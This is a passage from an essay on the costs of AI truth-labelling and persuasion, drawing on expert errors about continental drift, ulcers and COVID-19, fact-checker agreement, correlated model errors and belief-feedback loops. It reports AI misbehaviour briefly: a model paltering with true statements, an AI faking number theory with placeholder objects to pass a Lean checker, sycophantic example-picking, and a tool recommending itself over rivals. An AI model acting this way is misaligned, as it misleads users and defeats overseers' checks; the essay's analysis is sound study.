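Pellegrini (2019) quotes Oreskes's view that geophysical research, greatly expanded during the Cold War, reopened the debate over continental drift and eventually settled it. In the early 1960s Harry Hess proposed that new seafloor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. If he was right, reversals of the Earth's magnetic field should have left matching magnetic stripes in the rock that cooled on either side of a ridge. Surveys found the stripes, and by about 1967 most geologists had accepted plate tectonics, which incorporated Wegener's theory. In 1926 a panel of American geologists would probably have marked drift "false", while a European panel might have left it open.

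Ulcer specialists had better reasons for their mistake. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, made worse by stress. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed curved bacteria in stomach tissue, and in 1984 he and Barry Marshall reported in *The Lancet* that almost all their ulcer patients carried them. Most specialists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients had found none. Drugs that reduced acid also healed ulcers. The bacteria might have moved into tissue that was already damaged, and many people carry them without developing an ulcer.

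Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and developed an inflamed stomach, but this did not show that the bacteria caused ulcers. Treatment trials were far more persuasive. Hentschel and colleagues reported one in 1993, with about 100 patients whose duodenal ulcers kept returning. All took a drug that reduces acid, and half also took antibiotics. Within a year, ulcers came back in 8% of the antibiotic group and 86% of the others. In 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. For most of the decade before that, it would have been fair to label the bacterial theory "not yet shown" but wrong to label it "false".

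The World Health Organization (WHO) wrongly ruled out airborne spread of COVID-19 early in the pandemic. On 28 March 2020 it posted on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." In the accompanying graphic, the WHO (2020) said the virus travels mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air, and advised people to keep a metre apart and disinfect surfaces. It also called the claim that the virus was airborne misinformation, although many scientists already thought airborne spread was likely.

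*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the error to Charles Chapin, an American public health official who argued in 1910 that diseases spread mostly by touch or by droplets at close range. Chapin was fighting the ancient theory that foul air causes disease. In 1854, that theory had led London's health officials to reject John Snow's evidence that cholera spread through water. But Chapin overcorrected. His successors saw that people close to a patient were the most likely to fall ill and concluded that heavy droplets must be responsible. Fine particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so the observation also fits airborne transmission.

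The droplet theory also affected what the WHO accepted as evidence. One review it commissioned considered only whether researchers had found live virus in the air. Nobody had managed that for measles or tuberculosis, which doctors accept as airborne. Meanwhile, other evidence accumulated. The virus spread over long distances in quarantine hotels, and people caught it in hospitals despite surgical masks and eye protection.

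In July 2020, 239 scientists signed an open letter about airborne spread, and the WHO conceded that same month that it could not rule out spread through fine particles in crowded indoor spaces. *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of its statements, shows that the WHO first used the word "airborne" on 23 December 2021, almost 21 months after the tweet. Soumya Swaminathan, its former chief scientist, said in November 2022 that the WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier (Nogrady, 2024). The tweet stayed online because the WHO's policy is not to delete any communications, as it told The BMJ. That is good for accountability, but a model trained on web text may well learn from the tweet too.

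Several of Jimenez's co-authors had argued for airborne spread in 2020, so they were parties to the dispute. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* also finds that the initial guidance for British healthcare was flawed because it did not properly consider airborne spread. The inquiry wants future guidance to treat every plausible route as possible until there is enough evidence against it. A labeller who followed that rule in March 2020 would have marked the claim "unknown".

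The fourth case comes from history. In 1802 a journalist, James Callender, reported that Thomas Jefferson, then president, had fathered children with Sally Hemings, a woman he enslaved. Her son Madison said the same in an 1873 memoir. Jefferson's leading biographers dismissed the story well into the twentieth century. They thought such a relationship was out of character, pointed out that Callender held a grudge against Jefferson, and believed Jefferson's grandchildren, who said one of his nephews was the father.

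Annette Gordon-Reed, a lawyer and historian, re-examined this reasoning in *Thomas Jefferson and Sally Hemings* (1997) and showed that historians had accepted the white family's statements with little scrutiny while holding Madison Hemings's to a much harsher standard. A year later, Foster and colleagues published a DNA test in *Nature* that compared Y chromosomes, which pass almost unchanged from father to son. They found that the Y chromosome of a male-line descendant of Sally Hemings's youngest son matched that of the Jefferson family but not that of the nephews' family.

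The test ruled out the grandchildren's story for that son, but it could not distinguish Thomas Jefferson from his brother or other male relatives. Other evidence points to Thomas, including his records, which place him at his Monticello estate when Hemings conceived each of her known children. In 2000 the foundation that runs Monticello concluded that he was very probably the father of the youngest son and most likely of all her recorded children. Most historians now agree, though a group of scholars dissented in 2001. A model trained only on books published before 1997 would have learned to dismiss the claim, as the biographers did, because they wrote most of the books on the subject.

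### A claim that reopened

Hardly any specialist now disputes continental drift, the role of bacteria in ulcers or the airborne spread of COVID-19, and the case for Jefferson's paternity is strong. The claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory has not been similarly vindicated. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that the virus was man-made, and on 26 May 2021 it stopped, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. All that had changed was that more scientists and officials wanted the question investigated, though some people count this as another case of experts being proved wrong.

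The origin of COVID-19 was still unresolved in 2025. In June of that year, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that the weight of the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals to people. The group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information the group had requested. Among American intelligence agencies, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA leaned towards a laboratory origin, the last two with low confidence, while several others leaned towards a natural one, also with low confidence.

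Facebook's wording caused a further problem. "Man-made" covers a virus that scientists engineered, but a natural virus could also have escaped from a laboratory that was studying it. A moderator or a model that treated the two claims as one would have rejected the possibility of an escape based on evidence that counted only against engineering.

It was therefore too early to label the laboratory origin of COVID-19 true or false in early 2021, and it was still too early in 2025. A developer that changed the label from "false" to "true" would repeat Facebook's mistake of labeling the claim before the evidence had settled it.

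### Rejected claims that stayed wrong

Many rejected claims are never vindicated. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, using heavy water and a palladium electrode. Other laboratories began trying to reproduce the result within days. Most found no excess heat, and those that did could neither produce it reliably nor detect the radiation that fusion should give off. *Revisiting the Cold Case of Cold Fusion* (Berlinguette et al., 2019) reported that a research programme funded by Google had found no evidence of the effect after several years of work.

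The claim that vaccines cause autism became famous through a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children, which the journal retracted in 2010. Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children and found that those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine were no more likely to be diagnosed with autism than those who had not. But in November 2025, under a health secretary who had long promoted a link, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to question whether scientists had ruled one out.

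Official bodies can wrongly doubt experts, as South Africa's government did over HIV. Around 2000, President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and appointed an advisory panel that included both mainstream scientists and people who denied the link. His government restricted a drug that helps prevent mothers from infecting their babies, and did not begin a national treatment programme until 2004.

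*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) compared the number of people who received treatment from 2000 to 2005 with the number the government could feasibly have reached, judging partly by what Botswana and Namibia achieved. It estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths and to about 35,000 babies being born with HIV. The economist Nicoli Nattrass compared national policy with that of the Western Cape, a province that expanded treatment faster, and estimated 343,000 avoidable deaths between 1999 and 2007. Both death estimates depend on assumptions about how quickly the country could have expanded treatment, but they are close despite using different comparisons.

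Mbeki's panel was a case of false balance, though it looked like an open-minded inquiry because it included both sides. A chatbot that treated the cause of AIDS as a contested question would have looked similarly fair and could have contributed to the same harm.

### Why famous cases say little about the rate

Any list of vindicated outsiders like Wegener will overstate how often experts are wrong, because hardly anyone writes about the many theories of the Earth that geologists correctly rejected and then forgot. Suppose, for illustration, that experts reject 10,000 claims over a century and 50 of them are true. If historians write about 20 of those 50 and none of the other claims, every case in the history books will be an expert mistake, even though only 0.5% of the rejections were wrong.

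For the same reason, ridicule is weak evidence of whether a claim is true. Even if many great discoveries were ridiculed at first, it doesn't follow that many ridiculed claims are great discoveries, because there are many more bad ideas to ridicule.

The list can also mislead in the other direction, because it leaves out true claims that experts rejected and nobody revived. The Hemings case might have been one of them if there had been no old newspaper story, memoir or living descendants to test. So the famous cases cannot give even a reliable minimum for the error rate unless someone knows how many claims the experts judged.

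### What researchers have counted

Medicine comes closest to providing an error rate. *A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice turned out to be no better than what it had replaced, or than doing less. The evidence supported the practice in 138 (38%) and was inconclusive in the other 79.

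The 40% figure can't be extended to all of medicine, because researchers tend to test practices that they already have some reason to doubt. Nobody runs a trial to find out whether people with type 1 diabetes need insulin, for example. If researchers test 5% of established practices and overturn 40% of those, the share of all established practices that are mistaken could be as low as 2% or, in principle, close to 100%, because the other 95% are untested. The rate also depends on the denominator, since the same 146 reversals are only 11% of the 1,344 articles about any medical practice, new or old.

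Doctors had adopted many of the overturned practices because they made biological sense or because weaker studies supported them, though the claims behind them had never been settled. The result is still a serious warning against labeling a claim "true" because it is standard practice.

Replication projects repeat published experiments to see whether the results hold up. The best known, by the Open Science Collaboration (2015), repeated 100 psychology studies. Of the originals, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. Only 36% of the repeats found one, and the effects were on average about half as large. Results held up more often when Camerer and colleagues repeated laboratory experiments in economics (11 of 18, 2016) and social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (13 of 21, 2018). In cancer biology, Errington and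 colleagues (2021) managed to repeat 50 experiments from 23 papers. When the original had reported an effect, the effect in the typical repeat was 85% smaller.

A failed replication does not prove the original claim false. The second team may have used too few participants or got a detail of the method wrong. More importantly, these projects tested single findings, often new and surprising ones, whereas a settled claim normally rests on many studies. If each of five studies had a 40% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, the chance that all five were wrong would be about 1%. But errors are often not independent. Generations of infection specialists made the same faulty inference about droplets, so their agreement added little to the evidence. A labeller therefore needs to know how many experts agree and whether they relied on different evidence or reasoning.

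Researchers have mostly measured how often fact-checkers agree with each other. *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Lim, 2018) compared two American organisations, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. When both had rated the same statement, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly agreed about outright falsehoods and obvious truths but often disagreed about statements in between. Lee and colleagues (2023) found much higher agreement between PolitiFact and Snopes. After setting aside minor differences in the ratings, they found one conflicting verdict among 749 claims that both had checked.

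The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues set aside the kind of difference that lowered Lim's score. Fact-checkers seem to agree on whether a claim is basically right or wrong, but they agree much less on middle grades such as "half true", which are the ones that matter for paltering.

Fact-checkers can agree with each other and still be wrong. In April 2020, two fact-checkers who both relied on the WHO would have agreed that COVID-19 was not airborne.

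### AI fact-checkers

Developers who want to label millions of claims will probably use AI, and researchers already do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models try to change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults. They then used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers rated a subset of the claims, and their ratings correlated with the AI's at 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.88).

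That is a strong correlation, but it measures how closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether 84% of the AI's ratings were correct. If the AI had scored every claim 20 points too generously, the correlation would have been the same, though many more claims would have passed the researchers' threshold of 50 for calling a claim accurate. The correlation was strong enough for comparing groups of claims, which is how the researchers found that training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. It provides much less assurance about the label on any single claim.

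*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) shows another limit of checking claims one at a time. The researchers had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories and used a different AI system to rate the accuracy of 95,705 statements from the conversations. In one experiment, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its statements then scored 90 out of 100 when it argued for a conspiracy theory and 91 when it argued against one, but arguing for a theory still raised people's belief in it by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers think the model was paltering, or misleading people with true statements, which an AI fact-checker would have missed even if it rated each sentence correctly.

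Costello and colleagues also acknowledge that not all conspiracy theories are false. They let participants choose their own theories and treated conspiracy theories in general as a stand-in for claims with little credibility. In the first experiment, 101 people chose a theory about COVID-19, and some of them may well have picked the theory that the virus came from a laboratory. Such cases hardly affect an average over more than a thousand people, but they would matter a good deal to a developer training a persuader to argue against every such theory.

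The AI raters in these studies are old by late-2026 standards, and current models are probably better. But a comparison with human fact-checkers cannot show when an AI has become more accurate than they are, because it counts every disagreement as the AI's error, even when the AI is right.

### A proof that outsiders could check

In May 2026 an AI model was right about a mathematical question on which most experts were probably wrong. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got slightly more by rescaling the grid. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs would always be below n^(1 + δ) once n was large enough. OpenAI (2026) announced that one of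 its internal models had disproved this. For some fixed δ > 0, infinitely many values of n have an arrangement with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

The model found these arrangements by generalising Erdős's grid. It replaced the grid's whole-number coordinates with ones from more complicated number systems in algebraic number theory, a field that few people working on the problem knew well.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a companion paper that explains and simplifies the proof, nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) write that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. Timothy Gowers had thought about the problem a little but had never thought of trying to disprove it. A closely related conjecture had turned out to be true, and he expected this one to be true too. Thomas Bloom adds that Erdős always believed it, so most people who worked on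 the problem probably tried to prove it. Other mathematicians had also provided indirect evidence for the conjecture by showing that something similar holds for most other ways of measuring distance.

A labeller who polled mathematicians in 2025 would therefore probably have marked the conjecture "true". The mathematicians themselves were more careful and still called it a conjecture, and Erdős had offered $500 for either a proof or a disproof. In the terms used for the earlier cases, they favoured one answer but kept the label at "unknown".

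OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in announcing a breakthrough, but others could check the proof. Daniel Litt, whom the company asked to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, writes that he soon convinced himself it was correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. That version is 14,831 lines long and assumes only two earlier theorems, whose statements the researchers compared with the original sources by hand. A separate Lean version, more than twice as long, relies on the same two theorems. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave the problem to a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, and it arrived at the same central approach.

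Even here, some trust is still needed. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes another attempt to translate the proof into Lean, in which the AI lacked the number theory it needed and faked it with placeholder objects. The computer accepted this part although it proved nothing real. So a sceptic still has to check that the definitions mean what they should, but that is a much smaller job than judging the whole argument, and someone who distrusts OpenAI can do it or hire someone else to.

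Few contested questions can be checked as well as a proof can. Some of the scientific cases come fairly close, because a doubter could run the decisive test. Any hospital could give antibiotics to half of its ulcer patients, and any well-equipped laboratory could look for heat from a palladium electrode. These tests take longer than checking a proof and produce probabilities instead of certainty, but they do not require trust in the person who made the claim. AI could reduce the work involved in some of them, for instance by rerunning the statistics in a published paper whose authors have shared their data.

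The answers to historical questions depend on what evidence has survived and who controls it. The Hemings descendants could give DNA samples, and other laboratories could repeat the test, though historians still needed judgement to conclude that the father was Thomas Jefferson and not another Jefferson. The origin of COVID-19 is harder to establish because some of the most useful records, if they exist, are in China and outsiders cannot see them, so a more intelligent labeller would not have them either.

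Anyone can look up whether employment fell in a state after its minimum wage rose. Judging whether the rise *reduced* employment also requires an estimate of what employment would have been without it, which nobody can observe. Economists make this estimate using similar places where the wage did not rise, but they disagree about which places are similar enough. A developer that labels the claim true or false can publish its data and code so that others can repeat the calculation with different places. If the answer changes, the label depends on the developer's choice of places, and there is no proof that a sceptic could check instead.

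## What does a wrong label cost when one persuader speaks to everyone?

A developer that cannot prove its label for the minimum wage claim might still argue that the label is probably right, and that a persuader working from mostly correct labels will do more good than harm. Whether it does depends on how often the labels are right and how much damage the wrong ones do. The following calculation is only an illustration.

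Suppose a listener hears an AI argue both sides of a question, and the AI is better at arguing for the side labelled true. Let D be the listener's net movement towards that side, in points on a 100-point scale of belief, and let p be the probability that the label is right. The listener moves D points towards the truth if the label is right and D points away from it if the label is wrong. The expected movement towards the truth is therefore (2p − 1)D, so labelling errors shrink it just as they shrink a model's advantage for truth.

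Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) provide a realistic value for D in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, the revised version of their conspiracy study. When they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points when arguing against them and raised it by 4.6 when arguing for them, a difference of 6.4. With D at 6.4 and labels that are right 95% of the time, the average listener moves 5.8 points towards the truth. At 70% the gain is 2.6 points, and at 50% it is zero.

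This assumes that a wrong push does as much harm as a right push does good. If it instead does k times as much harm, the expected value of the push is pD − k(1 − p)D, which is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). For example, if a right push leads people to accept a truth one year earlier and a wrong push delays their acceptance by nine years, k is 9.

| Harm of a wrong push relative to the good of a right one (k) | Push pays only if p exceeds | Value per listener at p = 0.95 | Value per listener at p = 0.85 |
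|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +5.8 | +4.5 |
| 4 | 0.80 | +4.8 | +1.6 |
| 9 | 0.90 | +3.2 | −3.2 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0 | −12.8 |

D does not appear in the threshold, so making the AI more persuasive increases the possible good and the possible harm without changing how accurate the labels need to be. Overestimating that accuracy can make the push harmful. If k is 9 and a labeller who claims to be right 95% of the time is right only 85% of the time, the push does as much harm as the developer expected it to do good.

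The calculation subtracts one effect from the other, but each participant in the experiment heard only one side, so the result is a guess about what someone who heard both would believe. Part of the gap arose because GPT-4o sometimes argued against a theory it was supposed to promote. Among comparable conversations in which it would follow either instruction, the gap was 3.1 points, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero. The calculation also assumes that the AI is as persuasive when the label is wrong as when it is right. This may be too pessimistic, because an AI limited to accurate evidence should find less of it for a false claim. Finally, the calculation assumes that all claims are equally important and that listeners do not discount what they hear.

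Nobody has measured k, but there are reasons to think it could be large.

### One error for everyone

Suppose 20 advisers each speak to a twentieth of the public about a medical treatment, and each independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that they mislead more than half the public is less than one in a billion. If one equally accurate adviser speaks to the whole public, it has a 5% chance of misleading everyone.

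For a given error rate, the expected number of misled people is the same whether one persuader speaks to everyone or many persuaders err independently, so sharing an error does not by itself increase the harm. The harm does increase if errors become harder to discover as they spread, which seems likely. If one doctor in 20 prescribes a useless drug, somebody may notice that the other doctors' patients recover faster. That comparison is impossible if every doctor prescribes it.

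Shared errors also don't cancel out. *Networks* (2016), a survey of economic research, reports a result by Golub and Jackson about groups whose members repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours'. Such a group can learn efficiently only if the influence of its most prominent members shrinks towards zero as the group grows. Suppose one AI carries 20% of the weight in a society's eventual consensus, and a million people share the other 80%. The people's independent errors will nearly cancel out, but a fifth of the AI's error will remain however many people join.

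Consulting a second company's AI may not help much. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the standard formula for averaging correlated estimates, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, while three with correlations in the human range are equivalent to about two.

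*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had been guessing. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. These models are old now, but the pattern gives no reason to expect better models to make more independent mistakes.

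*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that whether models agree "too much" depends on what their agreement is compared with. Two models may both fail on a question because it is hard, even if neither influenced the other and they learned from different data. The cause matters for explaining the agreement, but the user still gets the same wrong answer from both models.

### Losing the people who would notice

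A persuader that convinces people of a wrong label may also reduce the number who keep testing it. Kevin Zollman gives an example in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Four medical researchers are choosing between an established treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only two test the new one, and both happen to get mildly discouraging results. Once all four share their findings, even the most optimistic puts the chance at only 46%, so all four use the old treatment and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at 56% and would have run another trial.

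Zollman then simulated small communities of such researchers thousands of times. Those who saw only their immediate neighbours' results settled on the better treatment more often than those who saw everyone's, but they took much longer. Zollman later applied the idea to the 1954 study that found no bacteria in ulcer patients, though other scholars have questioned whether that study ended the search.

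The simulations are weaker evidence against a central AI than they might seem. In an earlier model by the economists Bala and Goyal, an infinitely large community that would otherwise always find the truth could go wrong if it contained a "royal family" whose results everyone saw. But Zollman found that the total number of connections explained the errors better than how unequally they were spread. A community in which everyone saw one central researcher's results did better than one in which everyone saw everyone's results.

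Small changes to the model's assumptions can also shrink or remove the benefit of sharing less. In Zollman's simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) raised the new treatment's rate to 51% and found that limited sharing improved a six-person community's success rate by only about 2%. At 53% the benefit disappeared. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original figures, communities that shared everything found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, in 20 rounds on average. Those that shared only with neighbours always found it, but took 1,977 rounds.

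Rosenstock and colleagues therefore advise against restricting communication. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) adds that when an industry feeds scientists biased data, the scientists do best when they are highly connected to one another. These models do consistently show that a community benefits when its members disagree for a while, because someone keeps testing the unpopular option. On this evidence, a persuader does little harm by spreading results widely but could do a lot of harm by convincing researchers and their funders that a question is closed.

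Advice can narrow research even without an attempt to persuade. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated 100 research teams, each making 20 choices about method, with an AI that could advise on ten of them. When the AI recommended the leading team's choices to everyone, the variety of methods fell by 25% on average. Teams improved quickly at first, but those that could explore most of the options on their own often ended up worse off than teams without AI. The uniform advice gave lasting benefits only when teams used it moderately and the ten choices it covered were largely independent of the other ten. Advice tailored to each team worked under a wider range of conditions, but the simulated AI could always identify the single change that would help a team most, which no real adviser can do.

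Members of the public can also stop speaking up. In their latest experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their chosen conspiracy theory and say whether they would share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. Even people whose belief had not fallen became less willing on average. That is welcome when the theory is false, as nearly all of these were. But if a wrong label led the AI to argue against a true claim, some people who still believed the claim might stop defending it in public. The experiment cannot show how often this would happen, and AI arguments *for* conspiracy theories had much less effect on what people would post.

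An error may be easy to undo once somebody finds it, which would make k smaller. When the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and had the AI rebut its own false claims, belief in the conspiracy theory fell below where it had started. But the researchers knew which conversations needed correcting and corrected them immediately. In ordinary use, someone must first discover that the label is wrong, and users probably won't. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted their reliance on an adviser to the quality of its advice only when they were told the right answers.

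### Agreement that looks like evidence

Suppose an AI persuades most economists that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. The developer later surveys economists to check its label for that claim, finds that most of them agree, and becomes more confident in the label. But the survey mostly measures the AI's earlier success at persuasion, so it adds little evidence that the label is correct.

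*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of loop mathematically. People make their own noisy observations of some quantity and tell an AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result to everyone, and each person treats it as independent information even though it already contains their own opinion. They therefore count their own evidence twice, pass their inflated confidence back to the AI, and count the same evidence again when the AI next reports.

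Old evidence grows by a factor of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ on each trip from the people to the AI and back, where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. New observations arrive at a steady rate, so if the factor is greater than 1, the recycled evidence soon outweighs them and the group becomes certain of whatever its early, noisy observations suggested. If the factor is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the factor past 1.

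That may be harder than it sounds, even for a chatbot with a billion users, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues point out. They also acknowledge that fact-checking and an AI's independent sources of knowledge counteract the loop. A developer that trained its AI on employment records instead of economists' opinions would weaken the loop considerably.

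The researchers also used a small language model to simulate 100 people and an AI authority. On each of four political and social topics, opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can operate in ordinary language, but language models playing people may conform much more readily than people do.

Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed chatbot conversations from more than 167,000 users and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards when each of three new model versions arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They do not know what caused the drops. New versions may have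 attracted different uses, and a narrower range of topics is very different from a shared false belief.

Spiro checked whether the AI models' errors appeared in experienced human forecasters' predictions after ChatGPT's release and detected no influence. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters, who were considerably more accurate than the models, also had little reason to defer to them.

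The evidence of a loop is stronger within single conversations, at least among vulnerable people. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the influence came mainly from the person. Over time, the largest influence was the chatbot's earlier statements on its later ones.

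Even a rational listener can be misled this way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a chatbot that picks examples to fit what the user already believes. A user who takes them for a fair sample becomes more confident with each one while learning nothing about the world. The same thing can happen when a persuader picks examples to fit its label and the listener does not know about the label.

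A labeller could try to avoid the loop by counting only opinions that people reached independently, but that becomes difficult if everyone has used the same AI. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes simulations in which people feel pressure to agree with those around them. In these simulations, people's stated opinions reveal especially little about what they have observed when everyone is connected to one central individual.

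*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests two ways to weaken the loop. In its mathematical model, an AI can reliably improve what people learn if it retrains slowly on their beliefs, but not if it retrains too quickly. Separate AIs trained on local or specialised information do better still, and replacing them with a single global one makes people worse at learning about at least one subject. This would favour updating truth labels slowly and using separate labellers for medicine and economics rather than one system for every subject.

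### The cost of saying nothing

A developer that stays silent leaves people with the beliefs they already have, so a high threshold carries risks too, however prudent it looks. Participants in the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments began with an average belief of 55 out of 100 in their chosen conspiracy theories, and an AI fact-checker rated about 91% of those theories false. The researchers had asked for theories people were unsure about, so these figures are weak evidence about public opinion in general, but they show how much room there can be for improvement. The delay in treating HIV in South Africa shows how deadly a false belief can be when nobody corrects it in time.

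For some claims, k is less than 1. If a storm may be approaching, wrongly persuading people to leave means they spend a night away from home unnecessarily, while rightly persuading them may save their lives. Suppose the harm of a needless evacuation is a tenth of the benefit of a necessary one. The threshold is then 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, so it can be worth persuading people to leave even if the storm will probably miss them. But an AI would mislead them if it argued that the storm *will* hit. If the chance is 30%, for example, it should say so and argue that leaving is still worthwhile.

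Persuasion can also give people conclusions based on evidence they can't gather themselves. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning materials release a substance called phlogiston or take up oxygen. One group could observe only the gas absorbed, and the other only the change in mass. The first group favoured phlogiston even when the two exchanged predictions, and switched to oxygen only when the second group also shared how strongly it favoured each theory. But all of these simulated scientists kept both theories in mind, so they could still switch if the evidence changed. Listeners would lose that ability if a persuader left them with only one theory.

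### When the model knows more than its labellers

Training on a panel's labels can also make an AI less accurate than it would otherwise be. Suppose the panel labels 90% of claims correctly and the AI would label 97% correctly on its own. With k at 9, the AI does no net good if it follows the panel, whereas each push would be worth 4.5 points on average if it used its own labels. The training would also teach it to argue for some claims that it could have recognised as false.

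Kim and colleagues measured a version of this problem by using one AI's answers to grade other AIs. The grader underrated models that were more accurate than itself, because it marked them wrong when they correctly answered questions it had missed. It also overrated less accurate models, because it marked them right when they repeated its mistakes. A developer that chose between persuaders this way could reject the best one without any sign of the mistake.

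But the panel cannot simply defer to the AI, because the panel does not know the 97% figure. When the two disagree, the panel cannot tell from the disagreement alone which is right, and outside mathematics it will rarely have a proof to settle the question.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a risk of "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools steer people away from the truth without their noticing. Using a second AI to check the first doesn't solve this, because someone then has to check the second. The essay also warns of "trust lock-in", in which a tool that became popular early keeps people's trust by recommending itself over better rivals. A mediocre labeller could therefore be hard to replace even once a more accurate one exists.

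Forecasting partly addresses this problem, because events eventually show who was right. An AI that consistently predicted the next year's employment figures better than the panel would earn some trust on related questions. Forethought also suggests training models only on text from before a certain date and testing them on questions answered later. A developer could extend this to old scientific disputes, for example by giving a model everything published up to 1985 and asking what causes ulcers. If it beat the specialists of the time on many such disputes, that would be a reason to take its disagreements with today's panel seriously. It would be a weaker reason on the minimum wage, because the disputes researchers have resolved may have been the easier ones.

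## Would favouring true claims favour one political side?

Even a labeller with an excellent track record will look partisan if most of the claims it marks "false" come from one party. That party's supporters will say the labeller is biased, and the labeller will say the party makes more false claims. Either could be right, and a count of the labels cannot show which.

### How a fair rule has unequal effects

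Suppose supporters of party A and party B each write 1,000 social media posts. If 100 of A's posts and 50 of B's are false, a perfect labeller flags A's supporters twice as often. Now suppose each side wrote only 50 false posts. A labeller who dislikes party A and flags every false post plus 50 of A's true ones would also flag 100 of A's posts and 50 of B's.

More generally, let q be the share of a party's posts that are false, c the share of false posts that a labeller flags, and w the share of true posts that it flags by mistake. The labeller then flags a share cq + w(1 − q) of the party's posts. If it treats both parties alike, so that c and w are the same for each, their flagged shares differ by (c − w)(q₁ − q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the two parties' shares of false posts. When a larger share of one party's posts is false, this difference is zero only if c equals w, in which case the labeller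 is useless because it flags true posts as often as false ones.

The same arithmetic applies to a persuader. Suppose a developer lists 100 factual claims popular with each party and labels them all correctly, and 50 of party A's claims and 30 of party B's are false. A persuader that argued for the true claims and against the false ones would support 70 of B's claims but only 50 of A's. Party B would benefit even though nobody had tried to help it.

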